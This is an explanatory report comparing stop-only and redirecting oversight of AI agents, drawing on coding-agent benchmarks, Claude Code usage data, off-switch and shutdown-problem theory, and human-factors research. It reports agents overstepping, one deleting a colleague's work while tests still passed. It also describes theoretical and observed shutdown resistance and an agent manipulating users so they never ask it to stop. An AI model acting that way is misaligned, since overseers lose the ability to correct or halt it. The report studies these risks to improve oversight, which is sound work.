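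*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that InterruptBench lacks. The researchers saved an agent's state partway through a coding task and resumed it twice, once with a relevant change and once without. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged runs and 25% of the changed ones, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 62% and 18%. All 17 systems did worse after a change, even though the researchers had checked that each task could still be solved with the available tools.

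These drops are much larger than those in SWE-Touch, partly because the scoring is stricter. An agent must complete the task, preserve other people's valid work and, where the task requires it, consult current information. In one case, a colleague added a feature while GPT-5.6 Sol was repairing the same code. The agent first used the feature, then removed it. The run counted as a failure because the colleague's work was gone, but an overseer who relied on the original tests would have missed the loss because all 39 passed.

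Results also varied greatly with the kind of change. Huang and colleagues give credit when an agent succeeds both with and without the change, or when it finishes before the change arrives. When a user had edited the code, the best system scored 63.5%. When a new requirement or fact emerged mid-run, the best score was 16.2%, and 13 of the 17 systems scored zero. When a tool, an authorisation or the rules of a session changed, every system scored zero.

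That last result suggests a risk for overseers who redirect agents by changing permissions. The harness will block the forbidden action, but the agent may fail to find the permitted route or may damage other work while looking for it. However, every system may have scored zero partly because the checks were very demanding, so the result doesn't show that agents never cope with a changed permission.

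Scores were lower here when the change came late in the schedule, the opposite of Opus 4.5's results on the web. The difference between early and late changes was 20 points for GPT-6 Astra and 15 points for Fable 5.1. A late change may leave more finished work to reconcile with it. It is probably safest for an overseer of a coding agent to send a correction as soon as the need is clear.

### When users approve and when they interrupt

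Outside benchmarks, overseers must decide for themselves when to intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users do this. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

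Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move from management by consent towards management by exception. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Approval is the default setting, so some new users may not have changed it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. Turns may also last longer without approval requests, which would give users more time to interrupt each one.

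Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share | Closest power |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Redirection |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | Halt or redirection |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Halt, then human work |
| The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% | Takeover |
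| To change the requirements | 5% | Redirection |

The last column is an interpretation, because Anthropic did not record which power each user meant to exercise. On that reading, at least 37% of interruptions were attempts to redirect the agent, so a stop button alone would not have given these users what they wanted. Users may also interrupt an agent to return it to its original instructions. In one *SWE-chat* session, a user asked for changes to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

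Claude Code also stops on its own. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. Most of these stops therefore invited the user to steer. But an agent may ask unnecessary questions and miss the important ones, and Anthropic warns that its data does not show whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

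Frequent interruption does not prove that oversight is effective either. The 9% figure does not indicate whether those interruptions prevented errors, or how many errors passed unnoticed in the other 91% of turns. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise in interruptions among customers as good signs. Both could be, but then frequency alone cannot distinguish good oversight from bad.

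*PILOT in the Loop* (2026) uses a more informative measure, although the supervisor in its experiments is another AI model. The researchers read the records of successful runs and credited the supervisor only if it identified a concrete problem, the agent followed its correction, and the success came from the corrected path. With the model Kimi-K2.6, supervision helped in 19.7% of successful runs on hard tasks and in none of those on easy tasks. Measuring how many human interventions worked would require the same kind of tracing.

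### Who gives control back?

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents CowCorpus, a dataset that records what users do after taking control, which Anthropic's figures do not show. The researchers asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with an agent running on GPT-4o, which gave 400 runs. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each proposed action on the page, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

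People stepped in to correct errors, enforce preferences and get past pages the agent could not handle. Some preferences became clear only during the run. For example, a participant might not think to name a brand of toothpaste until the agent started choosing one. Some people took over before anything had gone wrong, because they remembered an error from an earlier attempt and feared they could not undo it if it happened again.

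For each user, Guo and colleagues calculated a handback rate:

h = (1/M) Σ bₑ

M is the number of times the user intervenes, and bₑ is 1 if the agent acts again after intervention e and 0 if it doesn't. A user who intervenes ten times and lets the agent continue after eight of those interventions has a handback rate of 0.8. The researchers sorted participants into four groups based on this rate and the frequency, amount and timing of human actions.

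| Style | Interventions | Timing | Handback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rare or absent | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Collaborative | Selective and short | Earlier | High |
| Hands-on | Frequent and extensive | Fairly late | Medium |
| Takeover | Infrequent | Late | Low |

The handback rate measures only whether control returned to the agent, so a handback counts even if the agent then takes a single useless action. A person who makes the last click of a purchase counts as keeping control, although nothing remains to hand back. Late interventions will therefore tend to have low handback rates, which may partly explain the "takeover" style. The researchers also chose to divide 20 people, all aged between 20 and 30, into four small groups, so the styles are better understood as descriptions of this sample than as established types of overseer.

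Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would intervene. Their best model was correct on 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that always predicts no intervention. Unlike that rule, the model found some of the interventions, but only 22% of them.

They built versions of the predictor into an agent that asked for input only when it expected an intervention. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original agent. This suggests that people prefer fewer requests for input, but it does not show that they caught more mistakes. A model trained on past interventions learns from when people did and didn't step in, including any occasions when they should have stepped in but didn't.

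### Why some developers restart instead

Developers may also do much of their oversight before the run begins. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026). The developers wrote standing instructions, listed forbidden actions, drafted plans with the agent and divided large tasks into small ones. Afterwards they reviewed the code or ran tests. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning.

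This does not necessarily conflict with Anthropic's picture of experienced users who monitor actively, because a person can interrupt an agent without having watched it closely. Several of the developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, and slowness was the second most common reason for interruption in Anthropic's data. The tasks were also small enough that checking the result was often easier than watching the agent. A later section covers how well people find errors when they do read an agent's trace.

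Two developers said that correcting an agent mid-run was inefficient or unreliable. One said that after a correction "it doesn't get back on track", so the developer stopped the agent, rewrote the prompt and started again. Another had noticed agents doing things nobody had asked for after 30 minutes to an hour, and blamed the accumulated conversation. Some developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because an agent may alter unrelated code while fixing one fault.

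Two complaints about agents from mid-2025 are weak evidence on their own, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. But Huang and colleagues found a similar result in a 2026 experiment. In five of their weaker systems, they first told the agent that something had changed, then gave it the current state of the files, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps raised scores by 6 to 9 percentage points, though only to between 11% and 18%. Removing the old conversation added the most in four of the five systems.

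The agents in that experiment kept their files and lost only the conversation, so starting fresh doesn't have to mean redoing the work. The overseer of the copying job can open a new conversation with a note of which records are done and which addresses are wrong, which gives the new run the progress so far without the old plan. To write that note, the overseer has to know what the agent has done and where it went wrong.

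## Is the power to redirect always worth more than the power to stop?

An overseer who can redirect an agent can usually also stop it, so the extra power seems to be pure gain. Suppose an agent proposes a plan that is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and a perfect overseer recognises every bad plan before it does harm. Stopping a bad plan yields 0, while redirecting the agent, we assume, turns it into a plan worth +6.

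| Oversight | Good plan (70%) | Bad plan (30%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Perfect stopping | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Perfect redirection | +10 | +6 | 8.8 |

A perfect overseer never does worse with the added power to redirect, because it can still stop the agent when that is better. But stopping accounts for 6 of the 7.8 points that oversight adds here, and redirection for only 1.8.

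Real corrections can misfire because the overseer gives the wrong instruction or the agent misapplies a good one. If a misfire has probability e and is worth −20, redirecting a bad plan is worth 6(1 − e) − 20e, or 6 − 26e. Redirecting is therefore better than stopping only if e is below 6/26, or about 0.23. At e = 0.4, an overseer who redirects every bad plan averages 5.7, which is worse than with only a stop button. An overseer who knew the misfire rate would stop the agent instead, so the extra power hurts only people who overrate their corrections. A later section covers how often people make this mistake.

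The threshold depends heavily on how much damage a failed correction does. If a failure loses 2 points instead of 20, redirection is better until e reaches 0.75. In InterruptBench, Claude Opus 4.5 still failed 45% of tasks after the user supplied a missing detail, but getting a walking time wrong does far less damage than deleting a database. The threshold also rises if halting does harm. A reliable stop makes redirection safer to try, because if the overseer can stop a misfiring correction before it does damage, the −20 becomes 0 and redirection is never worse than stopping.

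### Why an agent might wait for its overseer

This arithmetic assumes that the agent lets the overseer intervene. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have a reason to allow this. In their game, a human and an agent share one payoff, U, which is the value to the human of an action the agent is considering. The human can judge U, but the agent has only an estimate. The agent moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch, or propose the action and wait, or switch itself off.

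| Agent's choice | Human presses the switch | Human does not press it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human lets the action proceed only if U is not negative. By waiting, the agent keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Its gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

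Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, and E averages over the agent's beliefs about U. For the plan above, waiting is worth 7 and acting immediately is worth 1, so Δ is 6. With a rational human, Δ is positive whenever the agent's beliefs allow for both good and bad outcomes, because the human's decision gives the agent information about U. A power cut caused by lightning would give it no such information, and an agent that modelled the human's decisions as equally random would have no reason to wait.

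An agent that is certain about U gains nothing from waiting, and any human error then makes waiting worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. In their model, people err mostly when little is at stake, but a simpler model, in which the human chooses wrongly with a fixed probability q, is enough to show the trade-off. For the plan above, waiting is worth 7 − 13q, so it beats acting at once until q reaches about 0.46. If the agent instead puts the chance of a good plan at 95%, waiting is better only if q is below about 0.095. A confident agent therefore tolerates little human error, even if its confidence is misplaced.

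Making an agent as uncertain as possible about what people want would make it of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty reduced the value an agent could produce, and reduced it more when the agent had more actions to choose from. That is discouraging for general-purpose agents with many tools.

Later work extended the game to less convenient assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved it for any pattern of beliefs and human errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the human is imperfectly rational, the agent leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty may not be enough. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might not value learning, or might not be sure it would learn people's actual preferences.

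Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough if the human and the agent know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an agent that has obtained some code to delete files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The code works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

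| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The best policy for both of them is for the agent to run the older code without asking and wait only when it has the newer code, which raises the average to 1.75.

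The human's yes or no conveys too little here. If the human could tell the agent which version the computer runs, the agent would run only compatible code and the average would rise to 2. This favours steering, because an instruction can include facts that a veto leaves out. But Garber and colleagues show that partial improvements can backfire, since giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange limited messages, sometimes makes it optimal for the agent to defer less often.

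### Interruptions that teach the agent nothing

In the off-switch game, the agent should learn something when a human stops it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, wanted almost the opposite. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for an outdoor trip to 0.5, so the robot can learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

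A *safely interruptible* agent avoids this bias. Even after many interruptions, it eventually learns to act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own choices, so that it does not become part of the task. Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action from these quantities:

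Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, s′ is the next situation and Q is the estimated value of an action there. Q-learning uses the best available next action, while Sarsa uses a′, the action the agent actually takes. If a human forces that action, it enters Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a simple change can make Sarsa safely interruptible too.

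One of those conditions, that the agent must keep exploring, is awkward for a safety control because it means the button must sometimes have no effect early in training. The chance that the button works approaches certainty only over time.

Their analysis also assumes that the designers specified the reward correctly, so the interruption has no error to correct. That assumption suits a robot caught in the rain but not the copying agent from earlier sections, which reads addresses from the wrong column and would do so again after an interruption that taught it nothing. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) accordingly treats the property as one part of *corrigibility*, meaning that an agent lets its creators correct what they see as mistakes in how they built it.

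### Why useful agents may resist a stop

An agent without a learned bias can still have reasons to resist. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that suggest these requirements conflict.

Under the first theorem's assumptions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to shut down will try to cause it. The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Imagine an agent that discovers facts and, between runs of the same length, prefers the one with more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run and a long run with three facts each, it must prefer a long run with four facts to that short run. If each run can yield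 zero to five facts, there are 36 pairs of a short and a long run, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six.

The third theorem concerns patience. An agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 later would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. An agent needs some patience to be useful, but the more patient it is, the more it will give up to control the button.

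Some leading models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this evidence too limited to show that they would resist when resisting would be catastrophic. Thorstad also questions whether Thornley's theorems apply once a human has asked the agent to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something unpleasant it has found but still drop it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that gives weight to people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

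Like the off-switch game, this reply depends on the agent's goals and beliefs. It is also strongest for emergencies, which are Thorstad's subject. An overseer who stops a copying job on a vague suspicion gives the agent much weaker evidence.

Designers could instead train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Cullen and colleagues did this with agents that collect coins on a small simulated grid. Thorstad objects that such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, even when it could collect far more coins in the long run. Indifference to being stopped can therefore reduce performance.

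### Obeying a stop and keeping the overseer informed

An agent can obey every shutdown instruction and still prevent people from giving one. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, imagine a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might close whenever a user asked, yet shape the conversation so that the user never did. They therefore separate three conditions:

- *Obedience:* if the human asks for shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is the shutdown. The "do" means that this must hold even for requests the human would not normally make.
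- *Vigilance:* the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, continuing has a lower expected value than shutting down.
- *Caution:* shutting down has an expected value of at least zero for the human, so the agent cannot avoid it by making itself indispensable.

The agent affects the human's vigilance by what it reveals or hides. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that the human's expected value from such an agent is at least zero. A vigilant human requests a stop whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and an obedient agent then stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is not harmful on average.

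An expected value of zero is a low bar, however. An overseer who knew only the odds of the plan in the opening example would count as vigilant for letting it run, with an average result of 1. If the overseer could recognise and stop half the bad plans, the average would be 4. Adding perfect redirection would raise that to 4.9, while recognising the other half of the bad plans would raise it to 7, even with only a stop button. In this example, better information adds more than three times as much as the power to redirect.

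Making an agent indifferent to shutdown does not give the human that information. One method gives the agent a compensating reward when a human shuts it down, so that it gains nothing by influencing the decision. Carey and Everitt point out that this removes a reason to mislead the human but provides no reason to inform them. A copying agent built this way would have no motive to hide or mention that it had switched columns.

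An agent could also work out for itself when to shut down. Carey and Everitt show that such an agent can serve a person's present wishes while ignoring their commands, so good results don't prove that the human is in control. The agent may then obstruct someone who later simply wants it to obey.

### What redirection asks of an agent

The agent must not interfere with a halt that the harness enforces, and it must obey one that depends on its cooperation. For redirection to work, the agent must also give up its old goal, interpret the new one correctly and pursue it competently.

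Stopping has another advantage for designers, because it means much the same thing in every task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on what the agent is doing. Developers can test shutdown across many tasks, whereas each new instruction can fail in its own way. Thornley also notes that corrigibility, as originally defined, requires more than shutdown. The agent must repair a broken shutdown button, accept modification by people, and continue to do both as it changes itself or creates other agents.

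Redirection also gives an impostor more power. In the opening example, an impostor who stops a good plan causes a loss of 10 points, while one who changes it into a plan worth −20 causes a loss of 30. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, warns that people could exploit an agent's openness to new goals for narrow private interests, so developers must limit who can send updates and which ones the agent accepts.

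But Hudson's analysis also weakens the case that stopping is simpler. An agent that pursues a fixed goal has much the same reason to avoid shutdown as to avoid a new goal, because either would leave the old goal unfinished. Hudson's proposed remedy covers both. It first lets the agent refuse an update at no cost, then rewards it according to

R = Q(s, a₀) + δ · 1[accept]

Here Q(s, a₀) is the value, under the original goal, of taking an action while refusing updates. The agent receives this reward whether or not it refuses, so it gains nothing by blocking updates, and the small bonus δ gives it a reason to accept them. In one simulation, an agent had to cross a tile that might trigger a shutdown request. Agents trained this way usually crossed and accepted the request, while agents trained by the other methods tested almost never behaved as intended. This result is encouraging, but on realistic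 tasks developers would have to estimate Q, and the estimates could be wrong.

Hudson also finds that accepting an interruption partway through an action is a stricter requirement than accepting a new goal after the action ends, so stopping an agent abruptly can require more of its goals than redirecting it between steps. A harness can often stop an agent that doesn't accept the interruption, but it cannot force a model to pursue a new goal well.

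The main objection to relying on stopping is that it leaves the fault in place. Hudson lists three reasons to change an agent's goal: its designers specified the goal wrongly, the agent learned it wrongly, or people now want something else. Stopping the agent fixes none of these. For example, a copying agent that resumes with the same instructions will read the same column again.

People can make the correction while the agent is off, though. Thornley suggests shutting down agents that serve outdated wishes and replacing them with new ones, and Carey and Everitt think a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist later corrections. Stopping the agent first causes a delay, which matters little for a copying job that can wait until morning but a lot for an agent that controls something in motion.

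The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 followed this pattern of stopping, repairing and restarting. According to Perez, Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on July 1, after it trained a classifier to block the known method of bypassing their safeguards. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specified when a system may resume.

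## What happens when the designs are tested against each other?

Being able to redirect an agent helps only if the overseer notices that something is wrong. A person who plans or carries out part of a task may follow it more closely than one who waits to press a button, but the extra work may leave less attention for spotting errors. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested both possibilities by dividing tasks between a person and a computer in different ways.

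### Who plans, who chooses and who acts

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had 30 university students work on a simulated control task under ten levels of automation. Coloured boxes moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and paid a penalty for each one that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate them all, so either the student or the computer had to work out a strategy. Five of the ten levels show how the researchers divided this work:

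| Level | Devises strategies | Chooses one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Student | Student | Student |
| 3. Batch processing | Student | Student | Computer |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Student | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Student | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plan themselves and the computer helped carry it out, as in batch processing. They did worse when they and the computer devised strategies together. When the computer devised the strategies, it made no significant difference whether the student or the computer chose among them.

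For an AI agent, this favours an overseer who supplies the plan over one who picks from the agent's proposals. However, the most boxes reached the deadline under manual control, and the number fell as automation increased. The best design therefore depends partly on whether researchers count the work people do or the problems they miss.

The students who planned for themselves did so throughout the trial, but an overseer who can redirect an agent may do so once an hour or never. Kaber and Endsley distinguish monitors, who watch for signs that they should intervene, from supervisory controllers, who can also direct the system to a new goal or take manual control from moment to moment. They argue that both roles lead to similar problems, because both keep people out of direct control while things are going well. They also count people who accept or reject a computer's actions as out of the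 loop. On this view, a steering control that nobody uses does little to keep an overseer alert.

### Recovering after a failure

In one early experiment, researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. After the program failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with lower *situation awareness*, meaning knowledge of what a system is doing and what it will do next. How much control people had while the program was working strongly affected how much awareness they lost. The researchers thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

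*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a smaller difference in control. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified a target, but the pilot made the final decision on whether to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. They tracked more accurately with either kind of automation than by hand.

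This is close to a test of management by consent, and it suggests that reserving even one decision for a person can keep them more attentive. But the pilots who kept the decision also had an action to prepare for, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being able to refuse from the effect of having something to do. A faster response also doesn't show that a pilot would have recognised a wrongly identified target.

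A 2014 meta-analysis, which combined 18 studies including the navigation experiment, looked for a trade-off between performance while automation works and performance after it fails. The studies measured very different things, so the analysis compared only the order of their results. For each study, it ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. The measure was Kendall's tau, which in the simplest case, with no ties, is

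τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated condition had the higher result, and D is the number in which it had the lower result. τ is 1 if performance rises with every step in automation and −1 if it falls with every step.

| Measure | Studies | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
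| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation usually improved performance while the automation worked and made recovery worse when it failed. The effect on recovery was less consistent. Recovery got worse with more automation in five of the nine studies, showed little or no relationship in three and improved in one. Because the analysis used ranks, the averages don't measure the size of the effects. A τ of −1 could come from a delay of one second or one minute.

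The trade-off looked much stronger in six studies that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose actions, with τ at +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for recovery. If letting automation choose actions makes recovery worse, both forms of oversight carry that risk, because under either one an AI agent chooses its own actions until the overseer steps in.

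But the figure of −0.90 rests on very little evidence. Only two of the six studies contributed recovery data, and the same three researchers ran both. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) was one of them. Two of the three researchers also worked on the meta-analysis.

More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think simple and complex systems differ in kind. They also maintain that their own results from a process-control scenario contradict the trade-off. Their critics reply that the scenario used an unsuitable form of automation and did not measure routine performance.

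The objection partly applies to AI agents. In 14 of the 18 studies, the participants were students, often working on a simplified task with a small set of possible actions. An agent that can write its own scripts can fail in ways nobody listed beforehand. The trade-off probably runs in the same direction for agents, but there is little reason to expect it to be equally strong.

### Approving a conflict

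Management by consent depends on people understanding what they approve. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

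*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes two kinds of conflict. A *goal conflict* is a problem in the instruction itself, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the instruction may be sound, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an unexpected way.

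Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Someone who approves an agent's plan to copy customer records will probably check that the records arrive. If the agent's script also deletes the originals, nothing in the request prompts that person to check that the originals are still there.

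Poor feedback was part of the problem. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites a simulator study in which pilots opened the page that contained the information they needed, but nearly 25% of them still missed the error because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts. The second finding is surprising, since suspicious pilots might be expected to check more. It suggests that warning overseers not to trust an agent may not make them better at finding its mistakes.

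Olson's 2001 review also describes a 1999 simulator experiment, probably the same one, that included a system for loading clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice when an instruction told them to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or tried to fix an autopilot that was working correctly.

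Typing in an altitude is tedious, but it makes a pilot read the number. Pilots could probably reject a clearance with or without automatic loading. If so, the difference came from the work they did before deciding. It could therefore be safer for an overseer to type the name of the table an AI agent is allowed to delete than to click "approve" beside a name the agent supplied.

The cockpit evidence is less encouraging about redirection. In one study Olson cites, more than 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. Reprogramming is the nearest cockpit equivalent to giving an agent a new instruction. But pilots may reprogram much more often than they take over, so the figure doesn't show that an individual attempt to reprogram is more likely to fail.

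### AI agents with and without a person

Studies of AI agents more often compare an agent working alone with one that a person can help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises several. CowPilot brings in a person when a web agent gets stuck, which improved overall performance. Collaboration also helped on simulated and real tasks in Collaborative Gym, a framework for testing people and agents together. Magentic-UI lets a user plan with the agent, approve its actions and verify its answers.

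Results from these systems support involving people in the work, but they do not show which power produces the benefit. A person who gets a stuck agent moving again contributes knowledge and labour, which a stop button would not provide. With a system like Magentic-UI, an improvement could come from better plans, from vetoes or from someone checking the final answer.

Tang and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to testing stop-only oversight. They built 16 websites, each containing one *dark pattern*, a design that manipulates users into choices they might not otherwise make. One site pre-ticked a box agreeing to share the user's data, and another added an extra item to the shopping cart. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on the other eight.

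The overseers watched recordings. They could pause the video, let it continue as a sign of approval, or skip the task to show that they disagreed. They could not correct the agent or take over from it.

Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues say oversight helped in 14 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a result by nine percentage points.

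Much of the improvement may have come from the agent. The researchers had already tested Operator on the same websites without an overseer, and its behaviour there divides the tasks into two groups:

| What Operator did on its own | Tasks | People working alone | People overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the manipulation | 11 | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask the user | 5 | 33% | 54% |

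If the recordings showed the same behaviour, overseers could succeed on the first 11 tasks by letting the video play. On the other five they had to make a decision, and they did better than people working alone. But the agent's question was a warning that something might need attention, and people working alone did not get one, so the comparison cannot show how much the power to stop helped.

Stopping also counted as success on most tasks. Overseers often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them from the manipulation even if they hadn't noticed it, but left the task unfinished. An overseer who skipped every task would have avoided nearly every dark pattern without buying anything.

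Oversight made people slightly less observant. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected. One accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then returned to the website and decided they might be too small.

Some participants wanted more ways to steer the agent. One asked for its top three choices, and another wanted it to pause whenever there was a product to choose. The experiment did not test whether these controls would have helped participants avoid manipulation.

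### Does involvement keep people alert or overload them?

The navigation experiment, the weapon-release experiment and the results on automatic loading all support the view that involvement keeps people alert. In each case, people who had less to do responded more slowly or knew less. Tang and colleagues' participants also noticed less when the agent did the shopping.

Other results point to overload. Kaber and Endsley suggest that joint planning may have gone badly because generating strategies gave their students too much to do. Eight of Tang and colleagues' participants described switching between a panel showing the agent's plan and another showing its actions, and they often missed steps because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice. These participants had very little control, so a stop-only design can also overload its overseer.

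Both explanations can hold for the same person at different times. Olson says pilots perform best at moderate workloads. They become bored and monitor poorly when they have too little to do, and when they have too much, they concentrate on a few prominent signals and ignore the rest. Cockpit automation often makes both problems worse, because it removes work during the quiet cruise and adds it during departure and arrival, when pilots must enter frequent changes of route and altitude.

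An AI agent could create the same pattern. The overseer of a copying job may have nothing to do for an hour, then have to read a long trace, find the faulty column and write a correction while the agent waits or continues. More frequent approval requests would keep the overseer busy during that hour, but Olson and Sarter's pilots show that people can answer such requests without detecting the problem. It may help more to give the overseer a few decisions that require knowledge of the task, such as which column holds the current address.

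### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments isolates the difference between stopping and redirecting. People with more control usually also did more of the work, saw different information or dealt with the system at different moments, and any of these could explain a better result. The extra information matters particularly with AI agents, as in InterruptBench, where users supplied missing details.

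Which design does better can also depend on how they are scored. Suppose an agent runs 100 copying jobs and makes a harmful error in 20 of them. Under either design, the overseer notices 15 of the errors in time. An overseer who can only stop the agent halts those 15 jobs. An overseer who can steer it redirects all 15, but four of the corrections go wrong and cause harm.

| Oversight | Finished correctly | Halted without harm | Harmful |
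|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-only | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Steering-capable | 91 | 0 | 9 |

Steering led to 11 more successful jobs than stopping, but also to four more harmful outcomes. A benchmark that reports only task success would miss the additional harm, and one that reports only harm would favour an overseer who halts every job at the start.

Researchers could test the designs directly by giving two groups the same agent, the same planted errors and the same trace. Anyone who objected to an action would write the correction they wanted. For one group, the harness would halt the run and file the note. For the other, it would send the note to the agent and let the run continue. Both groups would read and write the same amount, so any difference in results would come from whether the correction stopped the agent or steered it.

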